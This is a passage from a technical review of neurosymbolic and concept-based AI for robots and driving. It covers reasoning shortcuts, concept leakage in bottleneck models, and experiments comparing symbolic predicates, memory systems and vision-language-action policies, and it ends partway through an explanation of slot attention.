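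This protection depends on what the training data contain. Suppose that every pedestrian in the training images stands at a red light. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would then cause no wrong actions, so two mappings would still fit the training data even with separate evidence. The same weakness appeared in a harder version of the digit experiments, where each training pair contained either two even digits or two odd ones, and only 16 of the 100 possible pairs were covered. Although the systems still read each digit separately, their F1 scores were between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits. An F1 score combines the share of reported items that are right with the share of true items that the system finds.

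Objects in street scenes also aren't separated the way digits are, so a system must work out which pixels show the pedestrian before it can pass only those to the pedestrian detector. People can draw boxes around the objects, which takes a lot of labor, or another network can find them, which introduces new errors.

### When the rule changes

A shortcut doesn't harm the driving as long as the rule stays the same. Suppose engineers put the trained extractor in an ambulance, which may pass red lights when its siren is on but must still stop for pedestrians. A switch signals when the siren is on, and the system then applies a different rule with the same extractor.

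If the extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light, the rules receive "red light, no pedestrian" and produce "go". The ambulance drives towards the pedestrian. Its log contains a correctly applied rule, and a formal proof that the ambulance always stops when the rules receive the symbol "pedestrian" would still be valid.

Of the 27 mappings that worked under the first rule, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another eight would only make it wait at red lights it is allowed to pass. The remaining four would lead to the right action in every scene under both rules.

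This suggests training on both rules from the start, which researchers call *multi-task training*. It has the same effect as training on a single task that combines the rules, so here it reduces the count from 27 to 4. The three remaining shortcuts get the traffic light wrong when a pedestrian is present, because both rules then require a stop whatever the light's colour.

In the 2023 digit experiments, one system trained on only three pairs of digits scored 0 on the digits when it learned addition alone, 38 when it learned multiplication alone, and 99.8 when it learned both. But adding a second task requires a second set of correct answers, and it does not always remove every shortcut. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give a small example in which a shortcut remains even though the system learns both the sum of two digits and whether the first is greater than the second.

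They also describe a simulated agent that has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door. The agent can swap the names "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing any reward, but the swap can cause trouble when engineers reuse the detectors for a task that needs only the gem.

### What correct actions can prove

Marconato and colleagues prove that when the rules give the same output for different combinations of concepts, even unlimited, error-free data of the same kind is not enough to single out the correct extractor. In statistical terms, the correct extractor is *non-identifiable*. This is because an extractor that reports one such combination in place of another, but is otherwise correct, produces the same outputs as the correct one, so any score based on outputs is the same for both.

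By a second theorem, some extractor has zero loss on the outputs and unlimited loss on the concepts unless each output in the data is compatible with exactly one combination of concepts. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination. It becomes infinite whenever that probability is zero, so it can be infinite even when the extractor reports most scenes correctly. If 40% of the scenes in the driving example call for a stop, a car could choose every action correctly and still misreport the concepts in up to 40% of scenes.

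Other theorems identify conditions under which learning succeeds. The simplest is that the rules give a different output for every combination of concept values. For example, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives four different outputs for the four combinations of two binary concepts, so a correct output reveals both concepts. Driving rules fall far short of this condition because they reduce many situations to a few actions.

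Ambiguous rules can be enough if something else restricts the extractor, such as separate processing. If those restrictions leave no deterministic shortcuts, then under certain assumptions any extractor that fits the outputs perfectly has the right concepts. The main extra assumption is that when two combinations of concepts lead to different outputs, a system that splits its probability between them must be less certain of its output than one that commits to the better choice. Common designs based on probabilistic logic satisfy this assumption.

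Those results assume unlimited data. For finite data, Marconato and colleagues review a guarantee for systems that apply the same detector separately to each of k objects. It requires the rules to give a different output for k objects of one type than for k objects of any other type. Addition meets this condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8. A rule that outputs whether two binary digits differ does not, since the output is "no" for both 0, 0 and 1, 1. A detector could then swap 0 and 1 without causing an error.

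When the condition holds, the error rate for concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate for outputs, so the guarantee weakens as scenes contain more objects. Ignoring the constant factor, a 1% output error rate allows a concept error rate of about 10% with two objects and about 40% with five. The root appears because misreading an object does not always make the output wrong. The output is certain to be wrong only when the detector misreads all k objects in the same way.

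Engineers can check some tasks for shortcuts before training. The program countrss, from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), counts the shortcuts that a task's rules and training examples allow. For the rule "an odd number of these three bits are 1", it found 24 possible shortcuts when the data covered every combination and 192 when there was only one example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a method that treats the problem as a set of constraints and checks whether the intended mapping is the only solution. Both approaches require precise rules, and countrss does not work for BDD-OIA.

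These theorems apply most directly to systems that learn concepts from final outputs. ConceptGraphs took its names from vision-language models pretrained on images paired with text. Marconato and colleagues expect such pretraining to act partly like concept labels and partly like multi-task training. They cite evidence that these models can misidentify basic visual concepts, and leave open whether the models have shortcuts of their own.

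### Shortcuts in driving data

BDD-OIA makes it possible to measure the problem on real images. It has about 16,000 training images from dashcams. Each comes with labels for 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "person", and for which of four actions are safe: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. (The 21st concept, "road clear", follows from four of the others, which is why Xu counted 20 free ones.)

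In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, a system whose outputs always obey its rules, on these images. They compared training on action labels alone with three other versions:

| Training | Action score (F1) | Concept score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a term that encourages varied concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
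| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. An engineer who looked only at the actions would have chosen the version without them, which had a concept score below 50. That version sometimes gave the same report for every combination of concepts that led to a particular action.

Shortcuts do not explain all of the shortfall. Even with concept labels, the system scored only about 60, so many errors must have other causes. Some came from the labels themselves, because annotators had marked the concepts that permit a left turn as absent in many left-turn scenes. The 21-point gain from 39 to about 60 is a better rough guide to the effect of missing concept labels than the full distance from 39 to 100.

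BDD-OIA has no images for testing a changed rule, so Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same concepts. It belongs to rsbench, their collection of tasks for studying shortcuts. They trained five systems on the ordinary rules and then tested them with the emergency exception.

| System | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) | Actions with the emergency exception (F1) |
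|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Neural network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The first two systems use explicit rules, but their concept scores are only slightly higher than those of the last two, which have no named concepts. To score the last two, Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract concepts from the networks' activations, which they warn adds noise. The concept bottleneck scored highest on concepts, but it received concept labels for about 700 examples. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its low action score to an output stage that was too simple for the task.

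All five did worse under the emergency exception, as the theory predicts. But lower concept scores didn't consistently come with larger drops. The network using CLIP had the lowest concept score and lost the least, while the bottleneck had the highest and lost 15 points. Poor grounding can cause failures when the rule changes, but this experiment doesn't show that it caused most of them.

Training may also fail to find a shortcut that exists. Xu trained systems on arithmetic with handwritten digits, with ten runs per task, and observed 94 shortcuts. All of them occurred when the digits had to multiply to zero, since one zero makes the other digit irrelevant. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead. Twelve other target values also allowed ambiguous readings but produced no shortcuts. Some of the 94 were probably ordinary misreadings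 that the zero concealed, since independent digit errors would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the observed 9.4.

The training method may matter too. Every system that applies the rules correctly can learn the same deterministic shortcuts, but Takemura and Inoue (2026) found in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that how engineers connect the rules to the network strongly affects how well the network avoids those shortcuts.

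### A few labels, or a warning

Labelling the concepts in every training example takes a lot of work, so Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used very few concept labels. Their network turns each labelled example into a vector, or *prototype*, for its concept, and assigns each new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. With one labelled example per concept, the concept score rose from 4 to 96 on the task with even and odd digits, and from 25 to 94 on a task with coloured shapes.

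The method needs images of the same concept to form a cluster, separate from the others. Images of handwritten digits cluster well. Street images can be harder to cluster because one image may contain a pedestrian, two cars and a traffic light, and the pedestrian may cover only a few pixels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better concepts on BDD-OIA, but according to the 2026 overview, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels remove every shortcut on that dataset.

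Another approach is to warn the user about shortcuts without removing them. A method called bears trains several extractors to get the outputs right while encouraging them to learn different concepts. One might label pedestrians as red lights, and another might label red lights as pedestrians. Averaging the extractors' concept values gives about 0.5 for each of these concepts but a value near 0 or 1 for "green light", on which they agree, so a user can see which names not to trust.

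A single ordinary extractor has trouble representing this uncertainty because it usually treats concepts as independent given the image. Suppose it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. If they are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rules give "stop" a probability of only 0.75, while the training target is 1. Training therefore pushes the extractor to become confident that at least one of the concepts is present, even if it is the wrong one.

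The bears method avoids this by combining several extractors that are each confident. Five to ten are usually enough, but each is a separate network to train and run. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses one network that fills in the concepts step by step, so each value can depend on earlier ones. Neither method can determine which meaning is correct, but annotators can use the methods' output to decide which concepts to label first. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing this way fixes shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing by an ordinary system's confidence.

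### Leakage

The discussion so far has assumed that people write the rules. In most concept bottlenecks, the output stage f also learns from data, so the model has more ways to reach the right output for the wrong reason. Even when concept labels make the concepts accurate, the learned output stage may not follow the intended rule.

It may also use information that the concept names do not mention. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, explain that a bottleneck assumes

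y ⊥ x | c

This means that once the concepts c are known, the image x provides no further information about the correct output y. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the assumption fails. The missing information then either is lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it.

For example, suppose a robot arm should push empty mugs away from the edge of the table but steer around full ones. The bottleneck has a concept for "near edge" but none for "full". Empty and full mugs are equally common, and all of them are near the edge.

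| Mug | True value of "near edge" | Reported value | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0.98 | Push |
| Full | 1 | 0.90 | Steer around |

Both reported values look like confident, correct predictions that the mug is near the edge, but they also indicate whether the mug is full. The output stage can therefore get every action right by learning to push when the "near edge" value is above 0.94 and steer around the mug when it is below.

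Suppose an operator sees 0.90, checks that the mug is near the edge, and corrects the value to 1. The arm then pushes the full mug and spills it. The correction was accurate but made the action worse. In terms of the four tests, the display is readable and "near edge" is correctly grounded if you round its values, but editing it doesn't have the effect you would expect from its name.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

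How easily a leak forms depends on how engineers train the two stages. In *joint training*, both stages learn together, and λ sets the weight of the concept error in the total loss. Measured by the same logarithmic loss as before, reporting 0.90 instead of 0.98 for half the mugs raises the average concept error by about 0.04. Without the hidden signal, the output stage can do no better than give two equally likely actions a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. With the signal, that loss can fall almost to zero. The leak therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is greater than about 16, and this threshold would be even higher if the gap between the two reported values were smaller.

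In *sequential training*, engineers first train the extractor on concept labels alone, then train the output stage on the extractor's predictions. The extractor's training doesn't reward it for encoding whether a mug is full. But if coffee makes the rim harder to see, full mugs may get slightly lower values, and the output stage can learn to use the difference. The advantage of training on the extractor's predictions is that the output stage adapts to the extractor's typical mistakes.

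*Independent training* prevents the output stage from learning such a signal. Engineers train it on the true concept values from annotators, so its input is 1 for both full and empty mugs, and it can't learn a threshold between 0.90 and 0.98. The arm then treats all the mugs alike and gets half of them wrong. The output stage is also never trained on the uncertain or mistaken values that the extractor will give it in use.

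Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the output stage would also stop this leak. But it would discard real differences in confidence, so the arm would treat a 0.55 like a 0.98. A better solution is to add "full" to the list of concepts, which restores the independence assumption in this example. To do that, designers must realise that fullness matters and obtain labels for it. They may miss the omission because the leak already lets the robot choose the right action.

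## Experiments with concept bottlenecks and symbolic predicates

Leakage makes it hard to measure how much accuracy is lost by using named concepts, because a leaking bottleneck can be as accurate as an ordinary network even though its concept names explain little of what it does. A fair comparison has to limit leakage before measuring accuracy.

### From labelled concepts to discovered ones

In 2020, Koh and colleagues reported that concept bottlenecks were about as accurate as end-to-end networks at grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds. When they corrected mistaken concept values, the final outputs became considerably more accurate. Both datasets came with concept labels, which Knab and colleagues point out are available for few real tasks.

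Knab and colleagues illustrate a correction with a photograph of a living room. The bottleneck wrongly gives "bed" a strength of 0.8 and outputs "bedroom". When a user sets "bed" to 0, the output changes to "living room" without retraining.

To avoid the labelling work, later researchers had language models propose the concepts. These don't always suit the task: the concepts proposed for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show.

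In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead took the concepts from an ordinary network that had already learned the task. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the first network's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They had GPT-4.1 propose a name for each feature based on ten images that activated the feature strongly and ten that did not.

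A name chosen this way is only a guess about what the feature responds to, so De Santis and colleagues trained a new bottleneck layer instead of attaching the name to the feature directly. For training labels, they had GPT-4.1 mark whether the named thing was visible in about 1,000 images per concept. The linear output stage multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds up the results. The whole process cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

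To compare bottlenecks fairly, they fixed the average number of concepts used per decision. They measured the size of each concept's contribution to a score, ignoring its sign, and counted how many of the largest contributions were needed to reach 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 50, 30, 16, 3 and 1, the count is three. The table gives accuracy when this count averages five.

| Images | Ordinary network | Best earlier bottleneck tested | New bottleneck |
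|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions (7 types) | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The new bottleneck scored 3 to 7 percentage points below the ordinary network, a much smaller gap than that of earlier bottlenecks. De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* that black-box models still outperform the new method.

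### Random words as concepts

De Santis and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the concepts mattered by replacing them with random words. In one earlier method, each concept was assigned to certain classes, and the labelling program looked for it only in images of those classes. With that method, random words matched the ordinary network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per decision. If a word is used to label only pictures of sparrows, learning to predict that label is almost the same as learning to recognise sparrows, whatever the word means.

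With the new method, real concepts beat random words when decisions used three to five concepts, but random words did about as well at ten or more. The accuracy a bottleneck gains from using more concepts per decision may therefore come mostly from leakage. Even with five concepts, random words did much better than chance, so relying only on what the names mean probably lowers accuracy by more than 3 to 7 points.

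The researchers also measured how well the bottleneck recognised its concepts. Given one bird photograph with a concept and one without, it scored the concept higher in the correct photograph about 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 81% of the time for skin lesions, and 67% for the worst tenth of the skin concepts. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for this test too, so the results measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with a dermatologist.

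There is less evidence on corrections than in 2020. De Santis and colleagues show one skin lesion that the bottleneck misdiagnosed as basal cell carcinoma because it predicted the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis. This shows that a correction can work, but one chosen case can't establish how often.

### Concepts for individual objects

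These bottlenecks detect that something is present somewhere in an image, but a robot usually needs to identify which object has which property, such as which of two mugs is full.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses a detector to crop individual objects out of the image. It then applies SpLiCE, a method that turns CLIP's vectors into scores for named concepts, to the whole image and to each crop. A linear output stage uses the combined scores.

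The main test was COCOLogic, a set of photographs sorted into ten classes by logical rules involving combinations, exclusions and counts, as in the class "Pair of Pets". An ordinary bottleneck scored 58.8%, and the version with object crops scored 68.8%. When the ordinary bottleneck was allowed as many active concepts as the object-crop version, its score rose only to 60.0%, so most of the gain came from separating the objects.

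The choice of detector mattered almost as much. The score was 68.8% with a detector trained on COCO, the same images and object types the researchers used to build the rules, and 62.4% with the general-purpose Segment Anything. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would be closer to the second case. The crops added only half a point on photographs of whole scenes, where single objects matter less.

How the system combines the scores affects what a person can learn from them. If the crops show a red mug and a white plate and the system adds up the scores, the output stage receives "red", "white", "mug" and "plate", and nobody can tell whether the mug or the plate is red. Keeping a separate list for each object shows which color belongs to which object, but it was generally less accurate than adding the scores or taking the highest one, probably because the output stage then has many more inputs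 to learn from. On COCOLogic, accuracy also fell when the system used more than three crops, since a duplicate or false detection can make a count wrong.

All the models compared were bottlenecks, so the results don't show how much accuracy they lost relative to an ordinary network.

### Too few concepts or too many to read

Knab and colleagues describe a trade-off behind these results. A bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts don't capture everything the task depends on. Engineers can recover the accuracy by adding concepts or using a more complex output stage, but both make the model harder to understand.

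A very short list of yes-or-no concepts cannot distinguish 200 species of bird, because five concepts have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Eight concepts have 256, which is enough in principle, but only if every species has its own combination and the network detects every concept reliably.

De Santis and colleagues compromise by having a large vocabulary but using only a small part of it for each decision. Their bird model has 278 concepts, and about five explain a typical decision. A person can easily read those five, but checking all 278 is much more work, and hardly anyone would check all 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

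A more complex output stage creates a different problem because it hides how the concepts led to the decision. With a linear stage, a person can see that "near edge" added 2.1 to the score for a detour and "mug empty" subtracted 0.4. If a neural network combines the concepts, the person can see only what the system detected.

### Safety rules over learned predicates

Image classification is only a partial guide to robots, which have to relate objects to each other and act over time. NEUPRO, a system that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, tested on photographs of real robots, judges whether a scene breaks a safety rule. Experts write the rules in first-order logic, which can make statements about any object of a given kind. One rule might be:

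unsafe if holding(robot, X) and sharp(X) and close(X, person)

A network called Grounding DINO finds the objects, and a small trained network estimates how true each predicate is. NEUPRO combines predicates with "and" by multiplying their values. If "holding" has the value 0.9, "close" has 0.8, and "sharp" has 1 because the background knowledge lists scissors as sharp, the rule's value is 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72. When several objects could break the same rule, a smooth version of the maximum combines their values, so one pair of scissors is enough to break it.

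These operations are all differentiable, so training on labels for the whole rule can adjust the predicates inside it. This saves labelling work but also allows reasoning shortcuts.

Ye and colleagues therefore checked the predicates directly. NEUPRO recognised eight of them more accurately than two general vision-language models did, although the test used only five images per predicate. Predicates also stayed accurate when the researchers reused them with other objects and in other rules, which would be less likely if they relied on a shortcut tied to one set of training photos.

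The main results come from REASON, a dataset that Ye and colleagues collected for this purpose. It has seven safety tasks, such as judging whether a knife points at a person. NEUPRO averaged 98% accuracy across the tasks, and an ordinary classifier averaged 91%. The largest gap was on "Near", a task about objects near an edge or obstacle, where NEUPRO scored 99% and the classifier 79%. Both scored 96% on a task involving a cabinet.

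The researchers trained a separate classifier for each task. A single NEUPRO model for all seven tasks scored 92%. On the same combined test, Qwen3.5, a general model with 9 billion parameters, scored 55%, with or without the rules in its prompt. DeepSeek-VL2, with 4 billion, scored 44% without the rules and 48% with them. Both general models are small by current standards, and neither was trained on REASON, so the classifiers are a fairer comparison for NEUPRO.

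Another test kept the spatial relation the same and changed the object. Holding a cup above a laptop counts as unsafe, but holding a towel there does not. NEUPRO judged every case correctly. Without the rules, Qwen3.5 got 96% of the soft objects right and none of the hard ones, which means it called almost everything safe. With the rules, it got 36% of the hard objects right. NEUPRO had a large advantage because its background knowledge already included the relevant object properties, so once it had recognised the cup, it only had to look up whether cups are hard.

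The explanations depend on the same knowledge. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the system marks a scene as unsafe because the gripper holds scissors close to a person. If the experts had forgotten to list scissors as sharp, or Grounding DINO had missed them, the system might have reported no violation and given no sign that anything was missing. NEUPRO judges single still images and does not control a robot, so these results don't show whether explicit predicates improve or limit a robot's movements.

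### A memory made of concepts

ECoMEM does control a robot. Liu and colleagues tested it on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which the current camera image isn't enough to choose the next action. For example, a robot that has to press a button three times should stop after the third press, even though the scene may look the same as it did after the first.

A fixed program first picks the concepts the instruction requires. Existing vision networks find and track the objects, while sensors in the gripper detect when the gripper is closed. ECoMEM's written rules use this evidence to build the records, such as the number of completed presses, and a small trained network turns each record into a vector for the VLA.

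ECoMEM succeeded in 82% of trials on average, compared with 91% for people controlling the robot and 45% for the next-best robot policy, which used a sample of past images. The VLA without memory succeeded in 18%, but this comparison means little because the tasks were designed to require information that such a VLA does not have.

The comparison with other kinds of memory is more useful, though it still favours ECoMEM. Its designers included a concept only if it could change the correct action when the instruction and the current image stayed the same. Counts, hidden locations and the order of events all meet that condition, and RoboMME tests all of them. An end-to-end system would have to learn from demonstrations which facts to remember.

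Liu and colleagues also moved the system to a real robot arm to see whether the concepts were useful there. In one task, which needed no new concepts, the robot had to carry a cup back and forth between two plates a set number of times. In the other, it had to scoop and pour beans, and the researchers added one concept that confirmed a scoop only if the scooper carried beans. Across both tasks, ECoMEM succeeded in 68 of 79 trials, and a VLA without memory succeeded in 5 of 58. The test included no other kind of memory, so it can't show that the memory had to consist of named concepts.

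ECoMEM did worst at inserting a peg, succeeding 41% of the time, compared with 8% for the next-best robot policy and 98% for people. The memory records which side the peg goes in, but the VLA still has to place it precisely.

Liu and colleagues also measured grounding on 95 test videos, and ECoMEM got between 88% and 100% of cases right for each of eight kinds of concept. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model they fine-tuned for the same job did about as well on current facts, such as whether the robot was holding an object. But it recovered the order in which objects went to their destinations at most 12% of the time, while ECoMEM always did. ECoMEM scored well above the 60% to 75% typical of scene graphs, probably in part because it tracks a few kinds of fact in simulated scenes instead of describing everything in a real room.

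Other experiments show how much the VLA depends on the records. Liu and colleagues retrained it without one type of information at a time, so it could learn to find a substitute in the images. Success fell from 84% to 18% on one task without locations, from 62% to 14% on another without counts, and from 60% to 12% on a third without the order of events.

Adding records also caused failures. When the system ran every recogniser in its library, it kept all the relevant records but added ones the task did not need. Success fell from 84% to 42% on one task and from 64% to 8% on another. This is a problem for transparency as well as performance, because the records strongly influence the VLA's actions, but not always in the way their meanings suggest. A person reading an extra record about an irrelevant object would expect it to make no difference.

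### Predicates that a robot invents

People chose NEUPRO's concepts and specified what ECoMEM's library should contain. Some systems invent their own predicates, which would save work and might improve coverage, but a person then has to be able to understand them.

Borys and Stepanova (2026) contrast two such systems in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*. VisualPredicator writes each predicate as a Python program that queries a vision-language model. A person can read the program for jug_filled(J) to see what it checks. In IVNTR, a symbolic component proposes a predicate and a neural network learns when it is true. According to Borys and Stepanova, IVNTR's developers say that the physical meaning of these predicates is hard to interpret.

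A plan from IVNTR can therefore be symbolic in form without being readable. It might be "make p7 true of the jug, then p4", which is similar to the renamed predicates in Harnad's argument. To find out what p7 means, an investigator would have to study the network behind it, as with an end-to-end policy.

VisualPredicator's programs are readable but not necessarily correct. Borys and Stepanova argue that a vision-language model can be unreliable when it judges a complex concept such as jug_filled in one step. They prefer to define complex concepts with rules based on simpler concepts, so that the perception system only has to judge the simpler ones.

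Borys and Stepanova tested the idea in a simulated world where a robot builds towers from blocks. From demonstrations, their program learned rules such as "stone blocks go on the bottom level" and a definition of a tower that works for any height. It then built towers of four blocks, although it had only seen shorter ones. The demonstrations never showed what belongs on the fourth level, so the researchers added that rule by hand. In this small but direct test of editing, the planner used the new rule correctly together with the learned ones.

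The setting was very favourable because the researchers chose the vocabulary and which rules to learn, and the program received perfect facts about every block instead of camera images. Even so, the learned rules did not always match the correct ones when a plan reached its goal. All the rules matched exactly after 243 demonstrations on average, or 77 when the researchers picked the demonstrations by hand.

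A predicate's learned meaning can also diverge from its name. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Atari games using rules with predicates such as left_of. They note that training such predicates for reward alone often produces poor or uninterpretable meanings, so they added a penalty for when a predicate departs too far from a general definition written by a language model.

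A strong penalty keeps "left of" close to its usual meaning but can lower the score. With a weak penalty, the meaning can drift until it no longer fits the name. Some drift is useful. In the game Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" came to require being on the same platform, and in Skiing, the learned "left" and "right" covered diagonal areas uphill of the flags, so the skier could start turning early. A person who took left_of(skier, flags) literally in a log would misjudge when it was true.

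### Neurosymbolic robots against vision-language-action models

Few experiments have tested a neurosymbolic robot and a VLA on the same task. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University ran the most detailed one, described in *The Price Is Not Right* (2026). A simulated robot arm had to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with blocks instead of the usual discs, moving a stack one block at a time without ever placing a larger block on a smaller one.

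The neurosymbolic system learned symbolic actions from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks. A standard planner arranged these actions into a solution, and trained networks carried out the movements. The VLA was π0, which the researchers fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions with three blocks. They tested one version that received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and another that received each step of a correct plan in words.

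| Task | Neurosymbolic system | VLA alone | VLA with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three-block puzzle | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzle (new to all) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes and about an eightieth of the energy needed to fine-tune the VLA.

Much of the difference on the three-block puzzle may come from how well each system handled the blocks, rather than from symbolic planning. If each of the puzzle's seven moves had an independent 87% chance of success, the VLA would finish 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of the time, close to the 34% observed. The same calculation gives 93% for the neurosymbolic system, which scored 95%. The estimate is rough, because many of the VLA's attempts failed early and those that got past the start usually succeeded. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the failures to imprecise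 movements rather than choosing the wrong order. Giving the VLA a correct plan did not help, as that version never finished the puzzle.

The neurosymbolic system probably moved blocks more reliably in part because its movement networks received the estimated position of each relevant block relative to the gripper, while the VLA had to work from the images. A robot could use those positions without a symbolic planner, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of explicit positions.

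The four-block puzzle is better evidence for planning. Both VLAs seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks, even when instructed to put the first block somewhere else. The neurosymbolic system computed a new plan from its learned rules.

The system also received a good deal of help. People labelled the high-level steps in its demonstrations and indicated which steps could follow which. The researchers trained a detector to find these particular blocks. At test time, a user specified the starting arrangement and the goal, whereas the VLA alone had only its four-word command. Nobody wrote the rules of the puzzle for the planner, but the form of the system's training data made them much easier to find.

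The task suits symbols almost perfectly because it has a few known objects and exact rules, and a short list of "on" relations fully describes every state. Duggan and colleagues limit their conclusions to structured tasks of this kind, such as industrial assembly. They also kept a default setting in π0's training code that did not match their data, though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern of results.

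An earlier paper on the same neurosymbolic method, *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), similarly reports that the learned policies it used for comparison failed completely at the Towers of Hanoi, even with 500 full demonstrations.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a related result in household simulations, though for vision-language models rather than VLAs. The model fills in only the few facts that a task depends on, and a symbolic planner then finds the actions. This approach succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated environment and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, far more than when the same kinds of model chose actions directly, one step at a time. As with ECoMEM, the improvement came from having an explicit program keep the records.

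A strong general model may have less need for a symbolic planner. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules of the puzzle and pictures of the start and the goal, and it wrote an optimal plan 84% of the time. Two much smaller open models never produced a valid plan. If general models keep improving, symbolic planners will be less necessary for such puzzles, but the plans the general models write would still be readable.

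Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*. A VLA controls the movements, and a graph records which steps are complete and which may come next. The researchers study clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. A person can check the progress of the task in such a system, but not why the arm moved as it did within a step.

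### Where named concepts help and what researchers measured

Named concepts have matched or beaten end-to-end learning mainly on tasks with clear rules, many steps, or facts the robot can no longer see. The Towers of Hanoi, RoboMME and REASON all fit this description, and their designers could list the relevant facts in advance. On ordinary image classification, where the relevant details are harder to list, the best bottleneck trailed end-to-end learning by 3 to 7 points. Explicit memory made robots much better at inserting a peg, but they still failed more than half the time because the task also needs precise movement. None of these experiments included folding a towel or untangling a cable, where short statements would describe the scene poorly and an end-to-end policy might well do better.

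A system can complete most of its tasks even when many of its symbols are wrong. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, built a system that stacks blocks in simulation. It recognised relations with an overall F1 score of only 0.68, and 0.52 for "on", the relation that matters most for stacking. It still completed 91% of its tasks, partly because it attached a confidence to each relation and looked again when the confidence was low, which raised success by 5 to 10%. Someone who read its symbols at a single moment would find many more errors than the success rate suggests.

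The main experiments on these systems say much more about performance than about transparency:

| System | Check that concepts match the scene | Test of changing what the system represents |
|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck | Agreement with labels from GPT-4.1 | One corrected diagnosis |
| NEUPRO | Eight predicates, five images each | None |
| ECoMEM | Eight kinds of concept, 95 videos | Removed, irrelevant or badly grounded records |
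| Borys and Stepanova's tower builder | None, since the facts were given | One rule added by hand |
| Duggan and colleagues' puzzle solver | None | None |

ECoMEM comes closest to fully testing whether the records control the robot, but Liu and colleagues removed or degraded information instead of correcting it. A more direct test would be to change a single record, such as the number of completed scoops from two to three, and check whether the robot stops. Koh and colleagues measured how such corrections affect image models in 2020, but none of the robot experiments here includes a comparable measurement.

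## Experiments with object slots in robot manipulation

Slots avoid a limited vocabulary because a network learns to form them without names or labels for the objects. They could let a robot represent objects separately while keeping details that no designer thought to name. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested slots on robot arms, mostly to see whether they helped the robots cope with changed surroundings.

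### How slot attention works

Most of these systems use *slot attention*, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). A vision network first divides the image into patches, often 196 in a 14 × 14 grid, and computes a vector for each. The system also creates a few slots, perhaps seven, and fills them with random numbers from a learned distribution. It then runs a sequence of three steps, usually three times.

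It starts by scoring how well each patch i matches each slot j, and a softmax turns the scores into shares:

M(i, j) = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

a(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σₗ exp M(i, l)

Here xᵢ is the patch's vector, sⱼ is the slot's vector, and k and q are learned functions that convert both to lists of D numbers. The sum runs over all the slots, so each patch's shares add up to 1. Suppose a patch of the mug scores 3 with one slot and 0 with each of the other two. The first slot gets 91% of the patch and the others get 4.5% each. One slot's share can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks, so researchers say that slots compete. Ordinary attention applies the softmax across the patches instead, so several slots could each cover the whole mug.

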